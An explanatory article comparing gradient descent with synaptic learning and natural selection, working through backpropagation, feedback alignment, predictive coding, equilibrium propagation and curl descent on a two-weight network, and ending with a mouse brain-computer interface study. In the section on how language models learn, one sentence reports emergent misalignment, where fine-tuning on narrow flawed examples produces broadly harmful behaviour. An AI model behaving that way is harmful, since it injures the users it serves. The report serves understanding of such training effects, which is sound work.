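# Does gradient descent resemble human learning, and does direct weight adjustment make learned behaviour predictable?

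## What is changed when a network, a person or a species learns?

Developers train almost all modern neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, by gradient descent. This procedure changes the strengths of the connections inside a network, a little at a time, to reduce the error in its output on a body of data. Animals learn largely through changes in the connections between their nerve cells. Natural selection acts instead on the genes from which each generation grows its brains. Writers on AI often reason from one of these processes to another, hoping that knowledge of brains or evolution will help them predict what a trained network will do.

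### Training a network with two weights

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. A weight is therefore a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Developers choose the arrangement of the units, and training sets the weights. Large language models have billions of them, but two are enough to show the procedure:

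f = w2 · w1 · x

The input x reaches a middle unit through the weight w1, and the middle unit reaches the output f through the weight w2. If x is 1, w1 is 0.2 and w2 is 2, the output is 0.4. Suppose the right answer, called the target, is 1. The loss measures how wrong the output is. Here it is half the squared error, ½ · (0.4 − 1)² = 0.18.

To lower the loss, gradient descent uses the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The loss changes with the output at a rate equal to the error, 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The output changes with w1 at the rate w2 · x = 2, and with w2 at the rate w1 · x = 0.2. Multiplying the error by each of these rates gives a slope of −1.2 for w1 and −0.12 for w2. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss.

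Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction opposite to its slope, by the size of the slope times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 rises by 0.12 to 0.32 and w2 rises by 0.012 to 2.012. The output is now about 0.644 and the loss about 0.063. A second step on the same example raises the output to about 0.79.

In a large network, the slopes are hard to compute. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would take as many runs as there are weights. Backpropagation gets all the slopes in one backward pass. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented it for networks of "neurone-like units". It starts from the error at the output (−0.6), multiplies it by w2 to find how the loss changes with the middle unit's output (−1.2), and multiplies that by the input to find the slope for w1.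 With more layers, the same multiplication continues back to the first. The general problem of working out which connections caused an error or a success, and so which to change, is called credit assignment, and backpropagation solves it by calculus. Backpropagation only computes the gradient; a separate rule then uses the gradient to change the weights (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025, *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*). That rule is usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data at each step because the whole dataset is too large to process every time.

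The change to w1 depends on the value of w2. A second network with w1 = 0.8 and w2 = 0.5 computes the same function as the first, 0.4 times the input, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them. But after the same training example at the same learning rate, the second network's output rises only to about 0.455, while the first network's rises to 0.644. If both weights of the first network were negative (−0.2 and −2), it would still compute the same function, but w1 would have to decrease for the output to increase. More generally, how a training example changes a weight depends on the rest of the network at that moment. This is one reason for doubting that a brain could run backpropagation, since a synapse would need information about the strength of other synapses further along the path.

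A network's developers choose the target and the loss, but not what the units in the middle come to represent. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and 12 relationships such as "father" and "aunt". Given a person and a relationship, the network had to name the relative. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 possible facts, it answered the remaining four correctly. One middle unit had come to distinguish the English from the Italians, another the generations, and a third the branches of the family. None of these features was explicit in the input, which had a separate unit for each person.

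### Learning in a brain

A synapse is the junction through which one nerve cell, or neuron, influences the next. Synaptic plasticity is lasting change in the strength of synapses. Its best-studied form is long-term potentiation, a strengthening that follows activity. Two papers described it in rabbits in 1973, and it can last for at least a year in rats, according to the review *Long-term potentiation* (Abraham, Bliss and colleagues, 2024).

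What makes a synapse change? Much of the answer is local. In Hebbian learning, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse strengthens when activity in the sending neuron helps to make the receiving neuron fire. The exact timing of the two neurons' signals also matters, and can decide whether the synapse grows stronger or weaker. But a purely local rule has no access to whether the resulting behaviour was any good. Neuroscientists therefore add a signal that spreads across whole regions, often the chemical dopamine, whose release tracks the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. García Fernández and colleagues describe the combination as three-factor learning:

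change in synapse = rate · (sending activity · receiving activity) · reward signal

Joint activity leaves a temporary tag on the synapse. If a reward signal arrives while the tag persists, the synapse changes, even if the behaviour that earned the reward is already over. Backpropagation computed a separate slope for each weight in the two-weight network, whereas here the reward signal is a single number broadcast to many synapses, and only their local tags distinguish them. The formula simplifies a lot, because real neurons also have mechanisms that keep their activity stable and forms of plasticity that do not involve synapses.

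Researchers can now observe connections changing as an animal learns. Abraham and colleagues report an experiment in which mice learned to balance on a rotating rod. Synapses between two motor areas became denser, but only between cells active during learning and only in the mice that mastered the task. Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026) studied much faster learning in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*. Mice could move a reward port toward themselves by raising the activity of a single motor cortex neuron chosen by the experimenters, and within 40 trials they were earning rewards more often. At the end of each day the team stimulated small groups of neurons with light and recorded how the neighbours responded. Pairs whose activity had become more correlated during learning also tended to influence each other more strongly afterwards. The relationship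 was statistically clear but weak (a correlation of about 0.06 across some 82,000 pairings), and the measured influence can run through intermediate cells. The result is good evidence that connections in motor cortex change with even brief learning, but it doesn't show which rule changed them.

### Natural selection

A species has no synapses of its own to adjust. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection, which Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, quotes: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Arthur's example is a population of finches in which a fraction p have long beaks. If long-beaked birds have a reproductive advantage s, then over one generation the fraction changes by

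Δp = s · p · (1 − p) / (1 + s · p)

Suppose 20% of the birds in a population have long beaks and leave 10% more offspring than the rest. One generation later, about 21.6% of the birds have long beaks. The population has changed because its members left different numbers of descendants, not because any bird's beak grew.

Biologists measure success in this process as inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism passes on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Selection changes brains indirectly, through genes. A gene variant can alter how a brain grows, what the animal finds rewarding or how readily its synapses change, and the variant spreads if animals with such brains reproduce more. What the animals learned does not pass into their genes. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes a generation as carrying out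 many billions of steps of learning, then dying and losing everything it learned, while selection slightly shifts the balance of traits.

There is also a limit to how much of a brain a genome can specify. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel put human DNA at three gigabytes and observed that this cannot hold the information for every synapse. Researchers call this limit the genomic bottleneck. Newborn brains are still not blank, and Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, had earlier given the example of the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. He agreed with Patel that DNA does not store the strength of each connection, and concluded that evolution must dramatically compress what it passes on. People disagree about how much evolution specifies and how much it leaves to experience. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*,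 answering a question from CuriousApe11 (2023), Steven Byrnes argues that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. He contrasts this view with that of a school around the psychologist Steven Pinker, which gives such learning a smaller part.

| | Gradient descent | Learning in a brain | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights of one network | The synapses of one brain | The frequencies of gene variants in a population |
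| What signal drives the change | The slope of the loss, computed for each weight | Activity at the synapse, together with broadcast signals such as dopamine | Differences in survival and reproduction |
| How often | After each batch of data | Continually, over seconds to days | Over generations |
| Who chooses the signal | Developers, through the data and the loss | Nobody directly: genes build the reward circuits, while other people and circumstances supply the experience | Nobody; the environment determines who reproduces (in breeding, the breeder does) |

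The top row is the basis for the concept of direct adjustment, which much of the later argument depends on. Direct adjustment is a learning process that changes the connections that produce behaviour, rather than a genome or other recipe that builds them. Gradient descent and synaptic plasticity both fit this description, but natural selection does not. Direct adjustment does not require gradients. Developers can also train a network with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move toward those that score best. This method borrows from selection but still adjusts the weights directly.

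### Four ways a language model learns

Language models are trained in several stages, and writers have compared each stage with human learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. In fine-tuning, the pretrained model is trained further on a smaller dataset, such as good answers to questions. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour outside the subject of that dataset. For example, training on a narrow set of flawed examples can lead to broadly harmful behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment.

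In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts rather than copying a correct answer. A person or a program scores them, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that developers now add reinforcement learning after pretraining, on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks. The name comes from the study of rewards and punishments in animals, but Karpathy doubts that people use much reinforcement learning outside motor skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop. He does not think pretraining resembles a childhood either, and calls it a "crappy evolution" that gives the model a starting point.

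All three stages change the weights, but in-context learning does not. When a user puts five examples of a new task into the model's input, the model often answers a sixth correctly with its weights unchanged. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes, for a broad family of networks, between fast changes of activity under fixed parameters and the slow learning that changes the parameters.

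Patel estimated how much storage a model has for text it was trained on and for text in its current input. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has about 0.07 bits of weight storage per training token. It uses about 320 kilobytes of temporary memory per token of current input, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space, not what the model retains, but they fit Karpathy's comparison of the weights to a hazy recollection of a text read a year ago and the input to the contents of working memory.

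In-context learning is therefore also a candidate for the counterpart of human learning. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman likens all of training to evolution and the use of the trained model to an individual's lifetime. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei places in-context learning between short-term and long-term human learning.

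### The two claims

The resemblance claim is that gradient descent is like the learning a person does in a lifetime, and less like natural selection. In the discussion of *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, a 2023 essay, one participant wrote that "brains are more like DL than evolution is". DL is deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. The claim rests mainly on direct adjustment. Another participant replied that brains might not use gradients at all. The claim can be about the rule that changes the connections, the internal features that result or the learner's behaviour, and evidence of resemblance in one does not necessarily apply to the others.

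The predictability claim is that adjusting a network's weights directly makes its learned behaviour predictable from its training data. Its defenders reason that evolution could influence human conduct only through a genome, with a lifetime of learning in between, whereas a developer chooses the examples and the loss, and every training step acts on the connections that produce the behaviour, so someone who knows the data should be able to foresee the result. Predictability here means how well someone can say, from the training data and before training begins, what a system will do on new inputs. It can differ between questions much like those the model trained on and out-of-distribution situations, which are unlike any in its data.

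Neither of the two claims implies the other, though people often assert them together. A network could learn just as a person does and be as hard to predict as people sometimes are. It could also learn in a way no brain does, and its behaviour could still be calculated from its data.

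## How could a brain follow a gradient without backpropagation?

Gradient descent and synaptic plasticity both change connections directly, but they may change them in quite different directions. Few neuroscientists think a brain literally runs backpropagation, but theorists have proposed several learning rules that use only the signals available at a synapse and still change connections roughly as backpropagation would. Other researchers doubt that a brain needs to follow a gradient at all.

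### Why neuroscientists doubted backpropagation

Doubts that the brain could use backpropagation arose soon after the algorithm became popular. Stephen Grossberg (1987), in *Competitive Learning*, compared it with rival models of learning. Kendall (2026), in *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model*, credits that article with the point that backpropagation is biologically implausible. Francis Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, objected that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects".

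The best-known objection is the problem that *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (Grossberg, 2020) calls weight transport. In the two-weight network f = w2 · w1 · x, the slope for w1 includes w2, the strength of the next connection. Signals cross a synapse in only one direction, so a brain would need a second connection running back from the output neuron, with a strength that always equals w2. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) reports that two-way connections between cortical neurons are more common than chance would produce, but that many pairs lack them. Pairs that have them would still need something to keep the two strengths equal.

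A related objection is that synapses have only local information, whereas how backpropagation changes an early weight depends on everything downstream. An ordinary artificial network has no units that hold the errors, because a separate program computes them.

Backpropagation also needs a backward pass. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, points out that this pass cannot begin until the forward pass has finished, and that the computer must store every unit's activity in the meantime. For a sequence of inputs, it must store the activity at every moment of the sequence. An animal has no obvious opportunity to stop for a backward pass. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise the algorithm in 1986, said in a 2017 interview that he was "deeply suspicious" of it and did not think the brain worked that way.

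### Sending errors back through the wrong weights

What happens if the backward connection has the wrong strength? Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, replaced the backward copy of the forward weights with fixed random numbers. They called the method feedback alignment. With B as the fixed backward weight, its rule for the two-weight network is

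change in w1 = −rate · error · B · x

change in w2 = −rate · error · w1 · x

Feedback alignment differs from backpropagation only in the first line, where it uses B instead of w2. With the earlier training example and learning rate, the starting weights w1 = 0.2 and w2 = 2 give an error of −0.6 and a loss of 0.18. If B is 0.5, w1 rises by 0.1 · 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.03 to 0.23, and w2 rises by 0.012 to 2.012, as it did with backpropagation. The new output is about 0.463 and the loss about 0.144. Backpropagation reduced the loss to 0.063 in one step, so feedback alignment is slower here, but it still reduces the error.

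The error falls because B and w2 have the same sign, so the feedback changes w1 in the right direction, though by the wrong amount. For larger networks, Lillicrap and colleagues give the corresponding condition that the signal reaching the middle layer must lie, on average, within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would send.

A random B will often fail this condition at first. With B = −0.5, the first step lowers w1 to 0.17 and the output to 0.342, further from the target. The output keeps falling for 16 steps, to about −1.19. By then w1 is negative, which drives w2 down until it is negative too. After 30 steps the output is back up to 0.89, and the weights settle near −1.67 and −0.60, whose product is 1. B stays fixed throughout, and the feedback becomes useful once w2 has the same sign as B. Lillicrap and colleagues saw the same effect in larger networks, where the angle between the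 two signals started at about 90 degrees and soon shrank. Feedback alignment therefore starts out unrelated to the gradient but comes to approximate it.

Their network with one hidden layer misclassified 2.1% of handwritten digit images when trained with feedback alignment and 2.4% with backpropagation. Deeper networks are harder to train this way. In *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* (2022), feedback alignment learned the same digits poorly in a five-layer network. In *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Nøkland sent the output error straight to each hidden layer through its own random connections, and reached zero training error even in very deep networks. On new digits and small photographs, the fully connected versions did almost as well as backpropagation. These tasks are easy by current standards,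 and *Diffusing Blame* (2026) cites a 2018 comparison by Bartunov and others in which biologically motivated algorithms generally did poorly beyond simple benchmarks.

### Letting activity settle before the weights change

In feedback alignment, errors still travel separately from the activity that produces the output. Predictive coding puts both into one circuit. Each unit has an activity, and a companion unit holds the mismatch between that activity and what the layer below predicts for it. During learning, the input and output are fixed at the example's values, and the activities in between adjust until they stop changing. For the two-weight network the rules are

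change in middle activity ∝ w2 · (output mismatch) − (middle mismatch)

change in a weight = rate · (mismatch at the receiving unit) · (activity of the sending unit)

With the output fixed at the target of 1, the middle activity moves from 0.2 to 0.44. The middle mismatch is then 0.44 − 0.2 = 0.24, and the output mismatch is 1 − 2 · 0.44 = 0.12. The middle mismatch is w2 times the output mismatch, which is how backpropagation relates the errors of neighbouring layers. But backpropagation's errors would be larger, at 1.2 and 0.6, and it would use the original activity of 0.2 rather than 0.44 to change w2. After one predictive-coding step, w1 is 0.224, w2 is about 2.005 and the output is about 0.449.

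Predictive coding generally approximates the gradient and equals it under special conditions. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) describes one such condition, in which the learning rule uses the activities from the original forward pass instead of the settled ones. The synapses need only local signals, and the circuit needs no signal to switch between predicting and learning, because the mismatches fall to zero when nothing constrains the output. However, the standard version pairs each unit with its own error unit, and Whittington and Bogacz know of no evidence for such one-to-one wiring in the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain. It also needs feedback weights as strong as the forward weights. Equal strengths can arise if both directions of a connection change by the same amount and old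 values slowly decay.

Equilibrium propagation, which Scellier and Bengio introduced in 2017, applies to any network whose activity settles by lowering a quantity called its energy. The network settles once with the output free. It settles again with the output nudged slightly toward the target, and then

change in a weight = rate · (energy slope when free − energy slope when nudged) / nudge strength

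Here "energy slope" means how fast the energy changes with that weight. In networks where any two connected neurons excite each other equally, the rule reduces to the product of the two neurons' activities after the nudge minus the product before it. This difference can be computed at each synapse from the activity of the two neurons it connects.

In predictive coding, the energy is half the sum of the squared mismatches. With this energy and a nudge strength of 0.01, equilibrium propagation estimates the gradient in the two-weight network as 1.143 for w1 and 0.121 for w2, against true values of 1.2 and 0.12. The estimates converge to the true gradient as the nudge shrinks toward zero and move away from it as the nudge grows. A very strong nudge forces the output onto the target and brings back the mismatches of 0.24 and 0.12.

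Real neurons do not generally have the kind of energy function this method requires. Kendall extended the method to the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a simple set of equations for a neuron that fires impulses, and trained a network with five hidden layers to a 2.8% error rate on the digits. The result applies only once the network has reached a steady state, and the best nudge was large, near 0.9.

### Prospective configuration and target learning

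Most people who worked on these settling networks tried to keep the change in activity small, to stay close to backpropagation. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that keeping it small suppressed the useful part. In what they call prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into activity that fits the correct output, and the weights then change to make that activity the normal response. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the activity changes as a result.

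In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing. Suppose a single middle unit feeds both expectations, and every weight and activity is 1. Backpropagation weakens the connections from sight to the middle unit and from the middle unit to sound. The expected smell, which was correct, then falls too, by half as much as the expected sound (for small steps). Under prospective configuration, the middle unit's activity first drops to two thirds. The smell prediction is then too low, so the connection to smell grows stronger and makes up for most of the loss. The expected smell falls by only a seventh as much as the expected sound.

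Song and colleagues found that this reduced interference improved learning in practice. In a 15-layer image classifier, the error on new images fell faster than with backpropagation. Their networks also did better when learning from one example at a time, from few examples or from two tasks in alternation. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which makes the comparison fairer, but the networks were small. Settling also takes a lot of computation on ordinary chips. Prospective configuration departs from the gradient of the loss by design, but it still lowers the error.

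Target learning departs from the gradient in a related way. It asks what activity each neuron ought to have had. *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex* (2025) describes neurons as learning to need less feedback to reach the desired activity. In symbols,

change in a weight = rate · (target activity − activity from the forward input) · (activity of the sending neuron)

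In the two-weight network, w2 is 2 and the target output is 1, so the middle unit's activity should have been 0.5. It was 0.2, so its error is 0.3. Target learning gets this error by dividing the output shortfall of 0.6 by w2, whereas backpropagation multiplies the shortfall by w2 and gets 1.2. If a neuron has a strong outgoing connection, backpropagation therefore changes its activity a lot because it has a large effect on the output, while target learning changes it only a little because that is enough to correct the output.

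The fixed weight of 0.5 in the feedback alignment example happens to be the inverse of w2, so target learning would make the same first change to w1. Lillicrap and colleagues similarly found that feedback alignment in their linear network came closer to this inverse rule than to backpropagation. *Hierarchical Target Learning in the Mammalian Neocortex* reports that a neuron model supported by biological data fits target learning well and is hard to recast as backpropagation. If so, a brain could reduce its errors without closely approximating the gradient.

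### Errors in dendrites and bursts

Where could a cortical neuron keep an error without a companion unit? The main excitatory cells of the cortex, called pyramidal neurons, receive input on branches near the cell body and on a separate tuft of "apical" dendrites further up. In the dendritic error model that Whittington and Bogacz review, the tuft receives feedback from higher areas, while nearby inhibitory cells supply a prediction of that feedback. The two cancel when all is well, and whatever remains is the neuron's error:

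change in a weight = rate · (sending activity) · (remaining signal in the apical dendrites)

The model's equations are a rearrangement of those of predictive coding, so it approximates the gradient equally well. Its error rate on the digits was about 1.96%, compared with about 1.7% for predictive coding. But its inhibitory cells must first learn to imitate neurons in the area above, and the model gives them special one-to-one connections to do this. Max and colleagues simulated models with dendritic errors, which failed to scale beyond two areas. Their own model uses two populations of pyramidal neurons, one for errors and one for the content of perception, with no one-to-one matching. It runs continuously, without separate phases, and reproduces backpropagation in the limit where error signals barely affect the neurons that carry content.

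Other models let the error travel as bursts. Strong input to the apical dendrites can make a pyramidal neuron fire several impulses in quick succession. In the usual form of the rule, the synapses onto a neuron strengthen when it bursts more often than normal and weaken when it bursts less often:

change in a weight = rate · (sending activity) · (burst rate − usual burst rate)

The neuron can then send ordinary information and teaching signals along the same fibre. Greedy, Zhu and colleagues propose in *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* that feedback between cortical areas controls this burst plasticity. Their simulated networks learned complex image recognition and tasks with rewards. How well burst rules match the gradient depends on the feedback, because the burst signal can be no more accurate than what arrives at the dendrites.

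### O'Reilly: the error is a change over time

O'Reilly (2026) argues in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* that the same neurons represent first a prediction and then the outcome, and that the error is the difference between the two states, so the cortex doesn't need a separate place for errors. O'Reilly showed in 1996 that such differences can approximate the backpropagated gradient. The 2026 paper, which is deliberately provocative, presents the idea as the only sufficient account of how the neocortex learns.

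On this view, a sufficient account must approximate an algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence, run on circuits the brain is known to have, and explain the chemistry at the synapse. O'Reilly thinks only backpropagation meets the first condition, since it trains essentially every powerful network in use. Hebbian learning picks up statistical regularities, but there is no reason to expect that it could train many layers.

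The proposed circuit runs through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. Cells in parts of the thalamus receive two kinds of cortical input. Many ordinary connections from higher areas produce a prediction of what is about to happen. A few very strong connections from lower areas, active only in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds, then impose what did happen. The thalamic cells never subtract one from the other. They pass on the prediction and then the outcome to the cortex, where two-way connections spread the change in activity to other neurons. A neuron whose activity should have been higher becomes more active in the outcome state, and its synapses can respond to the rise:

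change in a synapse = rate · (joint activity in the outcome state − joint activity in the prediction state)

The synapse could compute this difference by comparing a fast running average of its own activity with a slow one. In O'Reilly's theory, the enzyme CaMKII tracks the fast average and strengthens the synapse, while a competing enzyme, DAPK1, tracks the slow average and weakens it. This works if CaMKII responds faster than DAPK1, which the theory assumes.

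O'Reilly and three colleagues tested the rule on pairs of connected neurons in a dish. They drove both neurons at 25 or 50 impulses a second for 100 milliseconds, then at 25 or 50 for another 100, and repeated each pattern ten times. Synapses strengthened when the rate rose from 25 to 50, weakened when it fell from 50 to 25, and showed no net change when it stayed at 25 or 50. This result counts against a simple Hebbian rule, which predicts the most strengthening at a steady 50, where joint activity is highest. The rising and falling patterns also contain the same number of impulses, so the order of the two rates must matter.

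The experiment supports the proposed rule at one kind of synapse, under firing patterns the experimenters imposed. It cannot show that the thalamus delivers the right patterns in a living animal, or that many such changes add up to a gradient. Whittington and Bogacz objected that models of this type need a signal to distinguish prediction from learning. The circuit does answer this objection, since the regular bursts could be that signal and the outcome always arrives when the task is to predict the next sensation.

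The scaling condition is the weakest part of the argument. Engineers have found only one algorithm that trains large networks on digital computers, which is some reason to look for it in the brain, but evolution worked with different materials and over a far longer time. O'Reilly accepts that a more powerful algorithm could turn up but considers this increasingly unlikely. Researchers also disagree about the anatomy. O'Reilly sees no significant evidence that the cortex has separate error neurons, while Max and colleagues cite mismatch responses in many species and build their model on separate error neurons.

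### Learning from a single reward signal

Every rule so far gives each neuron its own error. In reward-modulated plasticity, all of them receive the same number. This can still produce the gradient, by trial and error. Suppose the activity of the middle unit in the two-weight network varies at random. When it is 0.1 above its usual value of 0.2, the output is 0.6 and the loss falls from 0.18 to 0.08. When it is 0.1 below, the output is 0.2 and the loss rises to 0.32. Dividing each change in loss by the change in activity gives −1.0 and −1.4. Their average is −1.2, exactly the slope that backpropagation computes, and no signal about w2 has travelled backward. The corresponding rule is

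change in w1 = rate · (reward − expected reward) · (random change in the middle unit) · x

The three-factor rule can do the same. If its reward signal is the difference between actual and expected reward, only the random part of the neuron's activity changes the weights on average.

The average therefore equals the gradient (for small variations), but any single trial can be far off. If a thousand neurons vary at once, the reward reflects all of them, and one neuron's contribution becomes clear only after averaging over many trials. Kendall notes that the variance of such estimates grows with the number of neurons or weights. When Lillicrap and colleagues trained a small linear network by this method, its error fell much more slowly than with backpropagation or feedback alignment. According to *Diffusing Blame*, reward-modulated rules have solved decision tasks, but nobody had shown them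 working in deep networks on benchmarks of continuous movement.

A brain could combine different kinds of learning. In O'Reilly's account, slower error-driven learning builds the internal features, and a faster kind of plasticity in the output neurons of the cortex and hippocampus adjusts how those neurons use them. In these output neurons, the temporary tag on a synapse lasts for several seconds.

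### Curl descent: learning with some of the signs reversed

O'Reilly assumes that a powerful learner must approximate the gradient. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic challenge this assumption in *Curl Descent* (2025). They start from the fact that the same local activity strengthens some real synapses and weakens others. Neuroscientists know of no mechanism that coordinates these differences to serve a common goal. One might expect a network to fail if some of its synapses do the opposite of what gradient descent requires.

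To find out, they took gradient descent and reversed its sign for all the outgoing synapses of some neurons. In the two-weight network, reversing w2 gives

change in w1 = −rate · error · w2 · x

change in w2 = +rate · error · w1 · x

From w1 = 0.2 and w2 = 2, the first step raises w1 to 0.32 and lowers w2 to 1.988. The output rises to about 0.636, close to the 0.644 that backpropagation gives, because the change in w1 has most of the effect here. With very small steps, the weights settle near 0.51 and 1.94 and the output reaches the target. Starting from w1 = 0.8 and w2 = 0.5 also gives an output of 0.4, but the first step lowers it to 0.375. The weights then circle around zero forever, while the output swings between about −0.45 and 0.45. The outcome depends on the overall size of the starting weights. With very small steps, w1² + w2² never changes, and the product of the weights can reach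 1 only if that sum is at least 2. The sum is 4.04 for the first start and 0.89 for the second. Where the weights settle, w2 is larger than w1, ignoring signs, so the correct change to w1 affects the output more than the reversed change to w2.

In gradient descent, each small step lowers the loss, so the weights can never return to where they were. Curl descent allows the weights to loop back, so it cannot be gradient descent on this loss or on any other function of the weights. Its name comes from "curl", the mathematical term for the rotating part of a flow.

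Larger networks have many weights, so a few reversed ones do less harm. Ninou and colleagues studied linear networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate another network of the same shape, and worked out when the solutions that gradient descent finds remain stable. If the reversed synapses lead into the hidden layer, stability requires roughly three or more hidden neurons per input. Below that, learning becomes chaotic and performance collapses. Up to half of the synapses from the hidden layer to the output can be reversed before the solutions become unstable, and even then the simulated networks often found other weights with low error.

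Reversing the sign of a weight's updates sometimes sped up learning. In a nonlinear network with 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, doing this to one of the 1,010 weights made learning faster than gradient descent across a wide range of settings. Gradient descent can slow down near a saddle, where the loss is almost flat although lower values lie nearby. Reversing one weight's updates can raise the loss for a while and move the network past the saddle.

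This is good evidence that effective learning doesn't require a gradient, but much weaker evidence about brains. The networks had two layers of weights, a single output and random inputs. Apart from the reversals, they used the exact errors of backpropagation, so the work doesn't explain how a synapse would get those errors. Ninou and colleagues also say that synapses with opposite rules may be compensating for differences between cells, and so carrying out gradient descent.

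### How much of the gradient?

The dispute depends partly on what "following a gradient" means. A learning step in the two-weight network is a pair of changes, so we can draw it as an arrow on a plane. Gradient descent gives the arrow that points most steeply downhill, and we can compare any other rule with it by measuring the angle between their arrows. The table makes this comparison for the first step from w1 = 0.2 and w2 = 2.

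| Rule | Change in w1 | Change in w2 | Output after the step | Angle to steepest descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | +0.120 | +0.012 | 0.644 | 0° |
| Equilibrium propagation, nudge 0.01 | +0.114 | +0.012 | 0.632 | 0.3° |
| Predictive coding, fully settled | +0.024 | +0.005 | 0.449 | 7° |
| Curl descent, w2 reversed | +0.120 | −0.012 | 0.636 | 11° |
| Feedback alignment, B = 0.5 | +0.030 | +0.012 | 0.463 | 16° |
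| Feedback alignment, B = −0.5 | −0.030 | +0.012 | 0.342 | 152° |

For a small enough step, the loss falls if the angle is below 90 degrees and rises if it is above. Any rule that lowers the loss at every step must therefore overlap with the gradient to some extent. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove a stronger statement. Every such step can be written as

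step = −(matrix) · (gradient)

where the matrix is symmetric and positive definite, which means that it can stretch space by different amounts in different directions but never turns an arrow by 90 degrees or more. This is natural gradient descent: the steepest way down once distances between weights are measured differently. The result also covers rules that raise the loss now and then but lower it over some longer period, because the average loss over that period then falls steadily.

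Curl descent is consistent with the theorem. When it starts from 0.2 and 2, it lowers the loss throughout, so the theorem applies, even though no single function has these steps as its gradient. The theorem doesn't cover the run that starts from 0.8 and 0.5, because that run circles without lasting improvement.

The theorem says little about brains, because the matrix can be chosen after the step is known. Shoji and colleagues offer a way to say how much work the matrix is doing. If ψ is the angle, the least distorted matrix that fits has a ratio of largest to smallest stretch of

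(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|)

The ratio is 1 for gradient descent, about 1.8 for a step 16 degrees away from it, about 14 at 60 degrees and about 13,000 at 89 degrees. In a network with a million weights, a step in a random direction is typically within a tenth of a degree of a right angle, and half of all such steps lower the loss. A learner that tried random changes and kept the improvements would therefore count as following a gradient in the weakest sense. A claim that the brain follows a gradient rules something out only if it specifies the loss, the period over which that loss falls and how small the angle is.

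## What do recordings from brains show about learning signals?

Nobody knows which loss a brain reduces, or how much any one neuron contributes to it. An experimenter who finds a signal in a neuron therefore usually can't tell whether the signal would help reduce the loss. Even a signal that would help may have little to do with backpropagation. It could give each neuron the right direction of change but the wrong size, in which case it isn't a gradient. A brain could also have something close to a gradient without passing errors back from area to area the way backpropagation would.

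### Ten neurons and a striped pattern

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided the first problem by choosing the loss themselves. They work in Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT, and *Nature* later published the study (the figures here are from the January 2025 preprint). In each of six mice they picked eight or ten neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, a region toward the back of the brain, and split them at random into two equal groups. A computer turned the activity of these neurons into the angle of a striped pattern on a screen:

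angle ∝ (average activity of the plus neurons) − (average activity of the minus neurons)

If the mouse turned the pattern to horizontal within 28 seconds, it got a drop of sugar water. The team set the threshold so that a mouse would succeed on about half the trials by chance. By the second week the mice succeeded on 80%, mainly by reducing the activity of the minus neurons. The plus neurons stayed about as active as before.

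Because the experimenters wrote the formula, they knew which way each neuron should change. Suppose each group has five neurons, the target difference is 1 and the current difference is 0.4. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to each plus neuron's activity is −0.6 · 1/5 = −0.12, and its slope with respect to each minus neuron's activity is +0.12. To reduce the loss, the plus neurons should become more active and the minus neurons less active, by equal amounts.

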